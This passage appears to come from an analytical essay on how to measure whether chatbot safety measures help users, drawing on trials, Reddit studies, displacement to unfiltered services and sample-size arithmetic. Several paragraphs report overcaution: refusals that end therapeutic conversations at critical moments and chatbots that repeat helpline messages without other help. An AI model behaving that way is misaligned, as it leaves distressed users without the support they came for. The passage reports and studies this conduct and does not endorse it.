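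Trials of whole products are easier to find. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks, and examined their social lives. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploratory trial of a mental health chatbot from Woebot Health that examined user safety. Neither trial can isolate the effect of a particular filter or crisis reply, because each tested a product and its safeguards together.

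Researchers who study mental health chatbots often don't look for harm systematically. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found that only two studies formally monitored adverse events and that none defined the term. If researchers haven't decided beforehand whether, for example, a panic attack after a chatbot's refusal counts, finding no adverse events is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

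The nearest evidence comes from social media. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment run with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. Researchers invited people who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot meant to change their behaviour, then compared their later posts with those of a control group. Only 12% responded. People who had been hostile before were less likely to have a positive conversation, and the paper suggests that the chatbots may have worked best on users who were already unlikely to be toxic.

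The low response rate limits what such a measure can achieve. Even if the conversations had halved toxic posting among the people who responded, the whole invited group would have posted only about 6% fewer toxic comments, assuming everyone posted at the same rate. A company that measured only the people who responded would report a 50% reduction.

The Reddit experiment involved people who had offended others, whereas a companion chatbot's suicide safeguard is meant for people in danger. Toxic comments are also common and public, so researchers can count them afterwards, but they can't see what happens to a suicidal user who closes the app. The experiment is therefore better evidence that companies could run such trials than that their safeguards would work.

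Companies already have much of what they need to run experiments, because they often release changes to a small share of users first. If a company picks those users at random and also measures the users without the change, the staged release becomes an experiment with little extra work. To detect a fall in bad replies from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 conversations in each group, each with a different user. The companion company could manage that. It can still help every suicidal user by comparing two reasonable crisis replies, such as a fixed helpline message and a longer conversation about whom the user could call.

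### People who leave or stop talking

Safeguards can also cause harm that is missing from a company's own figures. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a risky way and 100 of them would be harmed. The company adds a strict filter that halves the risk for anyone who stays, but 300 people dislike it and move to an unfiltered service, where their risk is double the original.

| Group | People | Risk | People harmed |
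|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After: users who stay | 700 | 5% | 35 |
| After: users who leave | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The number of people harmed has fallen from 100 to 95, but the company sees a fall to 35. If 350 people had left, the number harmed would have risen slightly.

The real share who leave is unknown, but there is some evidence from deepfake pornography. MrDeepfakes, one of its largest websites, closed in May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites for 48 weeks. They used the volume of other pornography on each site to predict how many deepfake posts there would have been without the closure and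 the law. Deepfake activity ended up at or above the prediction on all three sites.

That is good evidence against the idea that closing one site would reduce activity on the others, but weaker evidence that the total stayed the same. The posts that MrDeepfakes would have hosted disappeared with it, and some of the growth elsewhere may have come from better image tools, which would affect deepfakes more than ordinary pornography. On one site, the increase began before either event.

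Displacement also depends on how determined people are. Someone who already belongs to a deepfake forum will probably find another tool. Many of the people who asked Grok for a bikini picture might not have bothered if they had needed to find a specialised app, upload a photo and post the result elsewhere. Restrictions on a popular product probably do the most good against this casual abuse, but they do little against anyone willing to download an open-weight model and run it without a filter.

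When people lose a companion chatbot, those who don't switch to another service may be more of a worry than those who do. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what happened on Reddit when companies removed or changed AI companions. They listed 30 such events, half of which had safety or regulatory reasons, and analysed 7.1 million posts and comments around 19 of them. They used software to classify each post and comment for signs of distress. On average, the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5% when the change began, with a plausible range from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. The odds of anxiety rose by 10.1%.

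The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the change broke off the kind of contact users valued. All five events in which a company narrowed what users could say or role-play, a typical safety measure, were changes of this kind. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations.

These results should be discounted somewhat. Except for shutdowns and other complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included an event only if users had visibly complained about it, so changes that upset nobody are missing. Angry users may also have joined the forums, which would change who was posting rather than how anyone felt. The study also measured posts, not injuries. Still, a company that plans to remove romantic role-play should announce it early, let people keep their conversations, and expect some of them to be in real distress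 the week it happens. These steps take little effort and would be sensible even if the true effect were half as large.

Interruptions within a conversation can also harm users. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can feel like a rejection to someone in distress and leave them without support. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites one in which safeguards harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. These sources establish that such harm happens, but not how often. False alarms add to the problem, and a filter that wrongly flags one group more than others will interrupt that group more.

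Even the standard helpline message may prompt few people to call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 53 American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person got frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. However, 60% took some positive step, such as trying a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend.

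Even with no callers among the 53, the true share could be almost 6% by the rule of three, and higher if some of them never received a referral. If only 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate called, that would be 12,000 people, and Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that helplines reduce immediate risk for those who call. Chatbots should therefore keep showing the number. They should also offer something better to the many people who won't call, such as asking which friend they could see tomorrow and helping them write a message to that friend.

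*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that no earlier study appears to have tested what chatbots do once a suicidal user turns down a referral, and that current laws don't specify what they should do then. A company can therefore comply with a rule requiring a referral even if its chatbot handles the rest of the conversation badly.

### Why injuries are so hard to count

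Injuries are the outcome people care about most, but they are also the hardest to measure, because the company seldom learns about them and they may happen months after the conversation.

Public reports of harm show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to calculate how often it does. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from users and people close to them, including reports of hospitalisations and deaths. These came from people who chose to submit them, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or what would have happened without the chatbot.

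A proper trial would avoid these problems, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that one user in 100,000 suffers a serious harm each year and that a new safeguard prevents a fifth of these harms. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly risk without the safeguard and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when the safeguard does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.000008, n is about 35 million.

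So the trial needs 70 million people for a year, about 630 of whom would be seriously harmed. Only the largest companies could run it. The companion company, with a million users, would expect about five serious harms in the half without the safeguard and four in the half with it. Even if the safeguard worked exactly as hoped, the half with it would quite often have more harms by chance.

That calculation assumes that investigators can distinguish the harms in question from other harms, which they often can't. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, or roughly 15 per 100,000 people. If chatbots contributed to one of those 15 and the safeguard prevented a fifth of such cases, the rate would fall only from 15 to 14.8. To detect that drop from death records alone,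 a trial would need about 585 million people in each group, which in total is roughly ChatGPT's entire audience.

A trial can be far smaller if it includes only people at high risk. Suppose one in 1,000 users flagged by a filter for suicidal intent would suffer a serious harm within a year, and a better crisis response prevented a fifth of these harms. About 350,000 people in each group would then be enough, and OpenAI estimates that it sees more such users than that every week. Preventing a fifth of the harms would be harder in this group, though, because many of these people would be in danger for reasons that no chatbot could change.

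OpenAI would still need to find out what happened to these users. With permission, it could send a short questionnaire a month later, but people who have died or stopped using ChatGPT won't answer. It could ask a university to match consenting users with hospital and death records, so the company never sees the medical details. The users most at risk may also be the least likely to consent, so the results might not apply to them.

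Public health agencies could instead start with people who have been harmed. Hospitals could ask people treated after a suicide attempt whether they had discussed suicide with a chatbot, which one, and how it replied, and then ask the same questions of similar patients who had not attempted suicide. This wouldn't prove cause and effect, since people in despair may talk to chatbots more. But it would need hundreds or thousands of patients instead of millions of users, and it would include people who had moved to a service with no safeguards.
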